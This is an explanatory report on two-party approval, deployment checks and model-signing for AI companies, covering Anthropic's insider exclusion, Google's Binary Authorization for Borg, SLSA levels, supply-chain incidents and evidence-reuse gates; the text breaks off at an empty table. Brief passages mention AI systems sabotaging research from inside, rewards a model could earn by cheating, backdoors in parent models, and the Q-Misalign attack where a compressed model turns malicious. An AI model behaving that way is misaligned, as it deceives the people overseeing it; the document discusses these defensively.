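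In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic says that by January 2027 it aims to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for concerning behavior by insiders, "both human and AI". It aims to finish a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by July 2027.

All of these are the companies' own descriptions. The number of requests that approvers refuse would be a useful addition, since an approver who never refuses any may not be reading them.

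### The insiders Anthropic left out

On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under its new ASL-3 standard, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard is meant to protect against. It defines them as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Before that change, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

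Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. The weapons threat behind ASL-3 involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely to lead to this than theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic believed they did not significantly affect the risk. It was also concerned about AI systems sabotaging its research from inside, which generally would not require theft.

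The argument about numbers is weak, because a single thief can post the weights online for everyone. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise to resist organized cybercrime groups. An obvious way for such a group to get the weights is to take over the account of an employee who can request them. Two-party control is Anthropic's main defense against that, and it also applies to the excluded employees, so the company still tries to stop them even though it doesn't claim that it would succeed.

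By February 2026 Anthropic was giving a different reason, that defending against sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This is more candid than the 2025 explanation, and more worrying, because Anthropic had once called the protection unwarranted and was now saying it could not yet provide it. The exclusion remained in August, when, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said that no frontier AI developer met that bar.

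It is also unclear how many people the exclusion covers. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in many of their data centers. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but Habryka argued that such a team at one of these companies, with an executive's backing, would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could extract the weights without much difficulty.

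Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that he understood "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorized access, so the May 2025 change had put this threat out of scope. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would agree to it. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year.

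Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people. Readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access, and said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. He is probably right that a raid by a cloud provider is unlikely. But Habryka's complaint about the definition is still valid, because a company can't judge how many people it is excluding when readers of its policy disagree about the number by a factor of 40.

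### How many people should be eligible

The number of eligible people strongly affects the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each account independently has a 2% chance per year of being compromised. The chance that none of n accounts is compromised is 0.98ⁿ, and the chance that exactly one is compromised is n × 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹. Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance that at least two are compromised.

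| Accounts that fall within a year | Among 100 eligible people | Among five |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 87% | 10% |
| At least two | 60% | 0.4% |
| At least three | 32% | 0.008% |

If a release requires one author and one approver, an attacker needs two accounts. With 100 eligible people, requiring the second account lowers the risk that an attacker gets the accounts needed only from 87% to 60%. Cutting the number of eligible people to five without requiring a second account would lower it to 10%, and doing both would lower it to 0.4%.

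These figures overstate the risk in one way, because they count two accounts stolen by different thieves months apart, while an attacker needs to control both at once. If the company recovers every stolen account within a week, the chance that thieves control two accounts at the same time falls from 60% to about 7% for the group of 100.

Separating authors from approvers also helps. If any two of 23 people can release a change together, the chance that an attacker compromises at least two accounts is 7.7%. If 20 of them can only write changes and the other three can only approve them, the attacker needs one account from each group, and the chance drops to 2%.

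The figures understate the risk because they are based on the assumption that an honest approver always refuses a bad request. In the group of five, the chance that exactly one account is stolen is about 9%. If the thief makes one request and the approver wrongly accepts it one time in ten, that adds about 0.9 percentage points to the risk, more than twice the original 0.4% from a second stolen account.

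### Causes that strike both people

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If the accounts of an author and her usual approver are compromised independently, the chance that both are compromised in a year is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500.

Now suppose that a tenth of compromises strike both accounts. Each account has a 0.002 chance of falling in a shared event and a 0.018 chance of falling on its own. The chance of losing both is then about

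0.002 + 0.018² ≈ 0.0023

or 1 in 430, nearly six times as high. Most of it comes from the shared event, so adding a third person exposed to the same event would only reduce it to about 0.0020. The company would do better to replace the usual approver with someone who is less exposed to the same causes.

| Shared cause | How it defeats both people | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| One manager | The manager presses both to agree | Choose an approver who reports to someone else |
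| One laptop fleet | One flaw lets an attacker into both computers | Give approvers a different kind of device |
| One deadline | Both need the launch to happen on Friday | Choose an approver whose bonus doesn't depend on it |
| One help desk | An impostor persuades it to reset both logins | Replace hardware keys only in person |
| One test report | Both trust the same wrong number | Have the approver rerun some of the tests |

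An approver from a distant team may not understand the change well enough to notice a mistake, an ability the Air Force requires of its two-person teams. This is a good reason to require two approvers for high-tier changes. One can be a close colleague who understands the details, and the other someone from another team who has nothing to gain from the launch.

### Delay and executives who overrule

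A short list of approvers makes people wait. If four people can approve a change and each is free 30% of the time, nobody is free about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). A rota fixes most of this by keeping someone on duty at all times.

Limited evidence suggests that extra code review causes little delay. The extra reviewers in Meta's randomized trial caused almost no delay, but code authors could release changes without those reviewers' approval, so requiring it would probably cause more delay. Anthropic said in 2025 that its extra code reviews did not significantly slow its engineers, but gave no figures.

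A company may also decide that a long delay is worth it. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Each repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training.

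If an approval system is slow every day, people will find ways around it. They'll ask for a week's access when they need an hour, or bundle ten changes into one request that nobody reads properly. A company should measure how long requests wait. If the wait is too long, it can train more approvers or openly move some changes to a lower tier.

Executives can get around an approval gate without touching the software by calling the approver and asking for approval. An approver whose job and promotion depend on the chief executive may find it hard to refuse. Moving the approver to another team doesn't help, since everyone in the company ultimately reports to the chief executive.

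Someone has to make the final decision, and a company may reasonably give that power to the chief executive, but it can still make it visible when the executive overrules an approver. The executive's own account should not be able to deploy anything or edit the gate. The release record should name the executive and include the approver's objection, and the board should receive a copy. Removing an approver should count as a change to the rules and require the same second approval and one-day wait. Otherwise, an executive could replace anyone who refuses to approve a release.

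Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, and the chief executive can't change the policy without the board. Staff can report violations anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't work under the officer. Reports about the officer go to at least one board member.

However, this arrangement gives a lot of power to the officer, who proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and approves releases under it. This comes close to combining the roles of gate administrator and release approver. The board's control over policy changes helps, but the officer can still approve a release by interpreting a rule generously, without changing it.

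Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for any company whose models can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Such a company should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the most access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

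## Enforcing approval when software is deployed

A rule about who may release a model doesn't by itself stop someone who can log in to the servers from releasing one. Suppose a company requires every change to its chatbot to go through review and the deployment pipeline. On-call engineers can still copy a program onto a production machine by hand, because they sometimes need that access to make repairs. Anyone who steals one of their accounts can do the same.

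Checks inside the pipeline don't help when an attacker bypasses it. In one real case cited by SLSA, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file directly to the storage from which customers of Codecov, a maker of software-testing tools, downloaded its program. The file never went through Codecov's code review or build process, so neither could have caught it.

A company could try to close every route into production except the official one. SLSA says this works in theory, but calls such configurations "almost impossible to get right and keep right". If someone gives a backup tool more access than it needs, or forgets to delete an old script's account, the company has a second, unmonitored route into production.

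Checking each program at the point where the production system allows or blocks its launch is more dependable, because most deployment routes pass through that point. The remaining gap is that a person can start a program by hand on a single machine. Google deals with this by using the same check to control access to the credentials that a program needs to reach any data.

### How Google checks a program before starting it

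Google's Borg system starts programs on the company's machines. It launches more than 4 billion containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run) a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). Before Borg starts a program, the program must pass a check called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). Google later put BAB's main ideas into SLSA.

Suppose the engineer who wanted to raise the chatbot's maximum message length worked at Google. As of May 2024, her change would have gone through these steps:

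1. **Review.** She submits her edit to the central repository that holds most of Google's code. At least one other engineer must approve it, and the system's owners must agree to any change to their code.
2. **Build.** Google's build system turns the code into a program in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who request builds. A build can run almost any code, so Google designed the system to prevent one build from influencing another.
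3. **Provenance.** The build system signs a provenance record for the finished program.
4. **Policy.** The chatbot runs under its own service identity. The team that runs the service has written a policy on what code and settings may run under that identity, and changing the policy itself requires a code review.
5. **Check.** Borg's central controller asks BAB whether the job meets the policy. If it does, the controller issues a certificate, which the program uses to prove its identity to other services, and starts the program.
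6. **Recheck.** At least once a day, BAB compares running jobs with the current version of their policies.

The default policy has three requirements. Google must be able to trace the program to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months. The code must come from a specified place in the repository, which generally means someone reviewed it. Any settings supplied at deployment must have gone through the same review as code. The engineer's change meets all three, so the longer message limit takes effect.

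The daily recheck matters because a policy can change after a program has started. If the chatbot's owners tighten their policy on Tuesday, a job that passed on Monday may no longer comply. BAB then notifies the owners but doesn't stop the job.

### A deployment that skips the steps

Now suppose another engineer, who is on call for the chatbot and authorized to deploy it, builds a version on his laptop that copies users' conversations to a private file. He asks Borg to run it as the chatbot. His account passes the permission check, but Borg rejects the program because it has no provenance from Google's build system.

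He might then try the approved program with one extra command-line option that records every conversation in full. The digest matches and the provenance is valid, but the default policy also blocks this deployment because nobody has reviewed the option. An AI company needs this check as much as the check on the program, because system prompts, filter thresholds and routing rules often reach production as settings.

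Finally, he might find a machine where he can start his own program by hand. Borg's controller never issued that program a certificate, so it can't authenticate to the database of conversations as the chatbot. When Google announced BAB in 2019, it described BAB as a move from trusting a job's identity to trusting code. Before BAB, accepting the chatbot's identity in effect meant trusting everyone who could run something under it, rather than a particular piece of reviewed code.

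BAB has exceptions. Services without access to sensitive data can have a looser policy or turn the check off. In rare cases, a service can opt out of blocking and rely on the later rechecks. Google doesn't review every change that outside developers make to the open-source code it imports, and it uses other controls for some machine-learning development, where reviewing each experiment in advance is impractical. Google hasn't published how many deployments BAB has blocked or how many attacks it has stopped, so the case for BAB rests on its design and on Google's ability to run it at such a scale.

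### What the SLSA levels prove

SLSA gives companies outside Google a common scale for the same properties. Its current version, 1.2, released in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), has two tracks, and a project can score high on one and low on the other. The Build track covers how source code became an artifact, and the Source track covers how the source code reached its current state.

| Level | What it requires | What it supports | What can still be wrong |
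|---|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A provenance record | The artifact came from the stated source, if the record is honest | Anyone can forge the record |
| Build 2 | A hosted build service that signs the record | Nobody altered the artifact after the build | Someone interfered during the build |
| Build 3 | Builds that can't affect one another or reach the signing key | Nobody interfered during the build | The source code is malicious |
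| Source 1 | Version control | Everyone can identify the exact version | Anyone may have edited it |
| Source 2 | A permanent history of who changed what | Investigators can trace each edit | One person made a harmful edit |
| Source 3 | Continuous enforcement of the organization's own rules | The stated rules applied to the change | The rules are weak |
| Source 4 | Agreement by two trusted people | Nobody changed the code alone | Both missed the problem, or they colluded |

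SLSA's *Build* says that an attack on Build Level 2 may be easy, but that the level still deters people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could be fired. They can no longer claim that they released the wrong file by accident. SLSA recommends Level 3 for most software releases, though this usually requires significant changes to the build service.

For Source Level 4, SLSA's *Source* allows the two people who approve a change to be its author and a reviewer, or two reviewers if the author is an outsider. Their approval must cover the final version, so an author can't get a harmless edit approved and then add a line to it. The approval also applies to only one destination. If colleagues approve a change for an experimental copy of the code, someone must review it again before it enters the copy that the company deploys. Reviewers must be able to see clearly what the change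 would do.

Organizations can exempt a "trusted robot" from two-party review. One example is Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to outside libraries. The exemption requires that the robot act only in defined situations and that no single person can alter its identity or code.

A Source level also covers only changes made after the organization turned the rule on, so a project that reached Level 4 last month may still contain ten years of unreviewed code. If an administrator switches the rule off, even briefly, and someone makes a change, the organization has to start again from a new version. This makes it harder to suspend the rule quietly for a single release.

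Neither track covers an artifact's dependencies. A chatbot program at Build Level 3 can include a text-processing library with no level, so the company has to judge that library separately.

### Building the same check with ordinary tools

A small team can get much of this without writing its own version of BAB. For example, ten engineers might keep their code on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and run their chatbot on Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts containers much as Borg does.

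Teams begin by protecting the main branch, the copy of the code they release from. GitHub's *Defending against dependency supply chain attacks* recommends that every change to a protected branch go through a pull request (a proposed edit that others can inspect) and pass automated checks. The team should also require approval from someone other than the author, cancel that approval if the author later edits the change, and apply the rule to administrators and service identities.

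Next, GitHub's build service compiles the program and signs a record of its provenance, which GitHub calls an attestation. GitHub says this alone meets Build Level 2. GitHub's *Using artifact attestations* describes how projects can reach Level 3 by calling a shared set of build instructions instead of writing their own. Whoever controls the shared instructions can affect every build that uses them, so those instructions need the strictest reviewers.

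The pipeline also needs credentials to publish what it has built. Many pipelines keep a token, which works like a password, for months or years. With short-lived credentials, the pipeline instead proves which project and build it is running and receives a token that soon expires. PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python packages, calls its version Trusted Publishing.

The last piece is an admission controller, which lets Kubernetes accept or reject each request to run a container. In GitHub's setup instructions, the team installs the free Sigstore Policy Controller, tells it which signatures to accept and what policy to apply, and then turns the policy on for a namespace, which is one section of the system. In June 2025, GitHub's *Enforce admission policies with artifact attestations in Kubernetes using OPA Gatekeeper* (2025) announced a preview of the same check for a second tool, OPA Gatekeeper.

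A team can easily make the mistake of protecting one namespace but leaving another open, which an attacker can use instead. Another easy mistake is to write a policy that accepts any valid attestation. Anyone can get one by building software on GitHub, so the policy should name the team's own repository and release process.

The admission controller also only decides whether a container may start. An engineer with the database password on his laptop can run an unapproved program there and read the same conversations. To get closer to Google's design, the team should issue database credentials only to containers that have passed the check.

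Lees and Chuvakin suggest introducing the check in stages. A team first only records what the check would have blocked, then requires a signature from the official build system, and later adds further signatures, such as those of a vulnerability scanner and the testers. When several signatures are required, an attacker who controls the scanner still can't get a program through. Google began with monitoring, and found that its operations staff spent their time fixing existing problems instead of preventing new ones. It now typically enforces the rules on new projects almost immediately, and writes policies broad enough to cover future projects.

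Teams that publish software for others to install can require a person to approve each release. Since May 2026, npm, GitHub's catalogue of JavaScript packages, has offered staged publishing. According to *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* (The Hacker News, 2026), the pipeline uploads a finished package to a queue, and a maintainer must log in with a second factor and approve it before anyone can install it. This is two-party control only if the approver is someone other than the code's author.

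### Malicious releases with valid provenance

In December 2024, attackers released four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python library for machine learning. According to the security company Socket, the versions contained a hidden program for mining cryptocurrency. The attackers released the first two through the project's own pipeline by tampering with files that it reused from one build to the next. The pipeline built and published these versions with valid provenance, although the malicious code never appeared in the public source code.

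Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, said the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, the security firm that helped build PyPI's system, disagreed. According to Socket, he pointed out that the project's pipeline had produced valid attestations and that PyPI had verified them. Woodruff was right, because provenance shows only where a package came from.

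It did help the investigators, though. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the records showed the first two releases had come through the official pipeline, which narrowed the search to the source code and the build. The other two had no provenance. The attackers had published them with an old token that was still available to the pipeline and may have been left over from before the project adopted short-lived credentials. A gate that required valid provenance would have blocked those two and accepted the first two.

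Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant whose extension for Visual Studio Code had nearly a million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. In July 2025 an attacker added instructions to the extension that were meant to wipe users' data. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, traced this to a token in the build system's configuration that had too much access. The attacker used the token to put malicious code into the extension's public repository, and the next release automatically included it.

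AWS found that the code had reached customers but could not run because it contained a syntax error. The attacker's mistake, rather than any of Amazon's controls, protected customers. Provenance would not have helped, because an accurate record would have named Amazon's own repository and build system. Requiring a second person to approve every change, including changes made with the pipeline's token, would have given someone a chance to see the code before its release.

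Attackers exploited both weaknesses on a much larger scale in May 2026, when they published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. All the packages had valid provenance, and several reports said they had met Build Level 3. SLSA (2026) replied that the build service met only Level 2, because builds could affect one another and malicious code could reach the credentials used for signing. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its objection is sound, since Level 3 explicitly requires the isolation that was missing.

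SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* describes the August 4 attack, in which someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a library with about 127 million downloads a week, and pushed malicious code straight to its main branch. The official pipeline built and signed the code as usual, and within hours the malware had spread to more than 1,280 packages. The project needed an enforced second review (Source Level 4), since better isolation would not have stopped the attack.

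SLSA suggests two further defenses for when the official build can't be trusted. An independent party can build the same source on separate machines and compare the results. This would have exposed the first Ultralytics releases if the project's builds were reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same file. A company can also watch for suspicious releases. The malicious TanStack packages came from pipeline runs that had failed, so an alert on any release from a failed run could have caught them within minutes.

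### Limiting what the pipeline can do

A pipeline can easily end up with more power than any engineer, because it reads the source code, runs it and publishes the result. In a second bulletin on the Amazon Q case, AWS (2025) warns that code running in a build has "access to anything the build environment has access to". AWS therefore advises customers not to build outsiders' changes automatically, and to revoke the build system's permission to write to the repository unless it is absolutely necessary.

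A company can divide the pipeline into several jobs, each with its own service identity:

| Job | What it needs | What it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Test a proposed change | Read access to that change | Secrets, or write access to files that a release build will reuse |
| Build a release | Read access to the protected branch | Permission to edit source code or reach the signing key |
| Sign the provenance | The digest and the build service's own record | Any code from the repository |
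| Deploy | Read access to approved artifacts | Permission to edit source code, rebuild or change the policy |

Security tools need limited permissions too. A scanner needs permission to read a project's files, but not to publish them. In March 2026, attackers put credential-stealing code into Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that many teams run in their pipelines. One victim was LiteLLM, a gateway for AI models with 95 million downloads a month. GitLab's *Pipeline security lessons from March supply chain incidents* (2026) reports that the attackers took credentials from LiteLLM's pipeline and used them to publish two versions with a backdoor. Mandiant's *Proactive Defense* (2026), from Google's security consultants, reports that attackers now systematically target tools like Trivy because of the privileges they have inside pipelines.

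The Trivy attackers also moved existing version labels to point to malicious code. Teams that requested a version by its label got the new contents without warning. If they had specified the digest instead, as PyPI and SLSA both recommend, they would have kept the old file.

GitHub has since made some of its defaults safer. InfoQ (2026) reports that administrators can now restrict which users and which kinds of event can start a pipeline, and that runs started by untrusted events can no longer alter the stored files that later builds reuse. Attackers had tampered with such files in both the Ultralytics and TanStack cases. GitHub's engineers still say the problem has no single fix.

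Settings like these are also easy to get wrong. In January 2026, AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) disclosed that researchers had found a flaw in the filters that controlled whose changes could start builds in four of its public repositories. The flaw could have let an outsider gain administrative permissions over those repositories. The disclosure came six months after the Amazon Q attack, which had given AWS good reason to look for such flaws.

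### The emergency bypass

An approval check can prolong an outage if nobody has reviewed the repair, or if the checking system has broken down and is blocking everything. In either case, a developer at Google can deploy anyway by adding an emergency flag and giving a reason. BAB then records the job, the reason and a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service identity. If the job is still running at the next recheck, BAB flags it again.

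Google calls this a last resort, but its description sets no deadline for removing the unreviewed program. A company that copies the design should add one, because an emergency repair that works is easy to forget. These rules are a reasonable starting point:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may use the bypass? | Engineers on call, and only for services they run |
| For what? | Restoring a service or stopping ongoing harm |
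| What does the system log? | The account, the time, the reason, the digest, and a copy of the code and settings |
| Who hears about it? | The security team and the service's owners, immediately |
| When must someone review it? | Within one working day, by an engineer who took no part |
| When must it go? | Within three days, unless an approved version has replaced it |

Stopping the program automatically on the third day could bring the outage back. The system should therefore warn the owners well in advance, and only the security team should be able to extend the deadline. If the reviewer finds something harmful, the program should be stopped at once.

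Most outages don't require a bypass, because engineers can return to an earlier version that is still approved. The bypass should never cover new model weights or a looser safety filter. If the newest model fails, the company can bring back the previous one or take the chatbot offline until someone has approved a replacement. The bypass can cover a stricter filter, because a company may need one within minutes to stop a model from giving out something dangerous.

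An attacker who controls an on-call engineer's account can also use the bypass to run anything under the chatbot's identity, and the company then depends on somebody reading the alert. The alert should go to people who are awake and able to stop the program, and the account that used the bypass must not be able to delete the log or silence the alert. Where two engineers are on call, the company can require both to confirm the bypass. This takes a few minutes on the phone, but one stolen account is then not enough to use the bypass. The company should also count how often each team uses the bypass, since a team that needs it every week probably has a problem with its normal approval process.

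## Tying approval to a particular set of model weights

Google's deployment check exempts the iterative development of machine-learning code, which can run without prior human review. Google says other controls compensate for this, but doesn't describe them.

The exception is understandable, because a researcher improving the chatbot's model might try twenty variations in a week and discard nineteen. If a colleague had to approve each one first, she would spend much of the week waiting, and he would read a lot of code that nobody would use again. A company can instead let her experiment freely on machines that hold no users' data, and require approval when she wants to promote the model that worked. The approver then needs to know exactly which files she wants to promote, how she made them, and which tests those same files passed.

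### Why weights are harder to approve than code

Approvers have to rely on tests because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights. But people can observe how a model responds to only a small fraction of all possible inputs, according to Google's white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024).

Retraining a model is also a weaker check than rebuilding software from source. Liu and Tsai (2026) report in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that rebuilding produces identical files for more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system. A large training run costs too much to repeat just to check it, and a second run would be unlikely to produce exactly the same weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that training often spans several systems and includes improvised steps that nobody records centrally. Engineers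 can also add data or code to a run already under way.

Training data is also harder to review than code. The datasets are too large for anyone to read, and people don't always assign a new version number when they clean, copy or extend them.

### Recording how someone made a model

Since an approver can't read the weights or cheaply recreate them, she depends on a record of the model's lineage, meaning the data, code and earlier models behind it. For version 14 of the chatbot's model, the record might look like this, with invented values:

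| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parent model | chat-base version 6, digest 7b1e… |
| Training data | each dataset, with its version and digest |
| Training code | version 4d2a… of the company's training code |
| Settings | learning rate, batch size, random seed |
| Software and hardware | digest of the container image, type of chip |
| Output | a digest for each finished file |

The parent model matters because most developers start from an existing model instead of training from scratch, and a backdoor in the parent may survive in models derived from it. If researchers discover after a release that a dataset contained poisoned examples, the company can also use the record to look up every model that used it.

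People forget to fill in forms, so software should collect this information. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe several ways to do it. The training library can log each dataset it opens, but it will miss files that a researcher reads another way. Storage logs capture every file that anyone opens, but it is hard to match millions of low-level entries to particular models. The most dependable method is a sandbox that lets a training job read only the files on its declared list, though it works only if the company makes every team use it. Google found it difficult to add such records to existing training systems, and recommends starting with a unique identifier for every version of every model and dataset.

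Public models rarely come with a full record. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the labels on 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. Only 29.6% named a parent model, although some of the others may not have had one, and 7.1% named their training datasets. A company that builds on a public model will often have to write "unknown" in parts of its own record, and its approvers should see those entries.

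### From a finished run to a live model

The company can then tie its approval to the files in five steps:

1. **Record the run.** The training pipeline writes the lineage record while the run is in progress.
2. **Compute the digests and sign them.** A model usually consists of several files, including weights, settings and a tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces that the model reads). The pipeline lists every file with its digest in a manifest and signs the list. The digest of the manifest then identifies the whole model.
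3. **Test those files.** Each test result names the manifest's digest, the version of the test and the date, and the evaluator signs it.
4. **Approve the digest.** The release approver reads the results and marks that digest as approved in the model registry, along with where the model may run.
5. **Verify at loading.** The server recomputes the digests when it loads the model, and refuses to start if they differ from the approved ones.

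The pipeline should sign the model as soon as training ends. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, warns that an insider could otherwise tamper with the model between the end of training and its publication. A signature added after the tampering would mark the altered files as authentic.

The approval should refer to a digest of the weights because anyone with access can point a name such as "latest" at a different file. The Trivy attackers did this with version labels.

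### What lapses when the weights change

Suppose a company approves version 14 of a model on Monday. By Friday, the support team has fine-tuned it on 5,000 customer conversations, and the infrastructure team has quantized it, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 to make it cheaper to run. A researcher has also merged it with another model by averaging their weights. All three resulting models have new digests, so a gate that checks for version 14's digest rejects them.

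| Change to version 14 | What still holds | What lapses | What the new record must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The record and code review of the original training | The signature, the approval and all test results | The conversations, the fine-tuning code, and version 14 as parent |
| Compression | The record and code review of the original training | The signature, the approval and all test results | The compression tool, its settings, and any data it used |
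| Merging | The record and code review for one of the two parents | The signature, the approval and all test results | The other parent's full record, and the method of merging |

Teams may object to repeating every test, especially after a change that was only meant to save money. The case for new tests is strong after fine-tuning. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless. *Q-realign* (2026) adds that a dataset may contain unsafe examples that its users can't easily detect.

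The evidence on compression is more mixed. Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote in 2024 that compression did not lose enough precision to make a model's predictions wrong. Some later experiments found that moderate compression made models more resistant to jailbreaks, according to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*. But *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes experiments in which compression erased safety training while the model remained good at predicting text, so an ordinary quality test would have missed the problem. In other experiments, compressed models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that developers had trained them to forget. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) cites an attack, Q-Misalign, in which a model behaves well at full precision and becomes malicious only after compression.

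A compressed model may therefore be less safe than the original. It often takes the least work to compress the model first and then run the most demanding tests on the version that users will get.

The approver also needs to know that the compressed file came from version 14. A signature from the infrastructure team would show who supplied the file, but that team could have compressed something else. A second team can check by compressing version 14 again and comparing digests, which takes far less computation than repeating the training.

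Liu and Tsai tested whether outsiders could do this for the 200 most-downloaded collections of compressed models in GGUF, a popular file format. None of the 198 that qualified described the software environment used for the compression, so none provided enough information for the check. They then tried four collections that disclosed most of the other inputs. The published information alone did not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the network, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on one type of processor. A company that compresses its own models can record these details. A match would rule out tampering during the compression, but compression without tampering could still trigger an attack like Q-Misalign, so the safety tests remain necessary.

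One kind of fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and produces an adapter, a small file of adjustments that the server adds to the model when it runs. The digest of the original weights file still matches the approved one, even though the model may behave very differently with the adapter. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) argue in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that a check must cover the model, the adapter and the link between them. The manifest should list both files, and the approval should apply only to that combination.

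### The OpenSSF format and its users

Companies can use OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), instead of inventing their own manifest. The group's working group released version 1.0 of the signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The standard for the signature file followed in June.

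*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to sign and verify models. The signing program lists every file in the model with its digest, signs the list, and saves the result as a separate file, so the model stays unchanged and can be in any format. To verify the model, another program checks the signature, recomputes the digests, and compares them with the list.

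The signer can use a company certificate, an ordinary key pair, or Sigstore, a free service that ties each signature to a login and issues a short-lived certificate. Sigstore leaves developers with no long-lived key to protect, which probably matters for adoption. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that few people used a different kind of signing that Hugging Face had long offered, likely because managing the keys was laborious.

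NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the signing happens just before publication. Customers can therefore use the signature to detect tampering after that point, but not changes an insider made between training and publication. Google prototyped a different arrangement for Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the prototype signed each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and logged the signature publicly. This makes it harder to pass off a model as Meta's, for example, but the signature identifies only the uploader, who may not have trained the model.

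CoSAI recommends OMS and sets out three levels of maturity. A company first signs its models, then links each model's signature to those of its parent models, and finally adds signed claims about training and test results that software can check against a policy. The practices NVIDIA and Kaggle describe are mostly at the first level. CoSAI's recommendation isn't independent, since Mihai Maruseac, who chairs the OpenSSF group behind OMS, was also an editor of CoSAI's paper.

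### A gate that allows, quarantines or blocks

Signed claims are useful only if something checks them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a promotion gate that every model must pass before it enters a company's training, fine-tuning or production systems. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and provenance, and scans the files for malicious code. It can also use reports from security tools that monitor the model as it loads in isolation. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model, and records the reasons.

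In one example, a team downloads a model from a public site to fine-tune it. The model has no signature, and its file format allows code to run when someone opens the file. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, so the team can convert the files to a safer format or ask the publisher for a signature. If the company also opens the model in isolation and detects an attempt to connect to an unknown server, the gate blocks the model.

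Quarantining public models with incomplete records is sensible, because blocking them all would stop too much work. Someone other than the person who wants the model should decide when to release it from quarantine. But if evidence is missing for one of the company's own models, that should block its release, because the company's pipeline was supposed to produce the evidence.

Tan and colleagues haven't yet tested the gate. They plan to measure how many attacks it catches, how much delay it adds, and how often it blocks harmless models. Whether teams accept the gate may depend on the last of these.

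### When an old test result still counts

Rerunning every test after every change is expensive, so companies reuse earlier results. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, set out when this is safe. In their scheme, a gate accepts an old result only if all of these conditions hold:

- An authorized tester signed it.
- The rules for that test have not changed.
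- The company still plans to use the model for the same purpose and in the same setting.
- Every input that the test depends on still has the same digest.
- The result has not expired.
- The model passed.

The gate also determines which tests the model needs without relying on the program that schedules them, so a scheduling mistake can delay a release but can't let an untested model through.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried nine ways to get past this gate and two simpler ones. For example, they edited a failed privacy test to say "pass", had the model's developers sign their own robustness result, and submitted a high-risk system as low-risk.

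| Gate | What it requires | Tricks stopped, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
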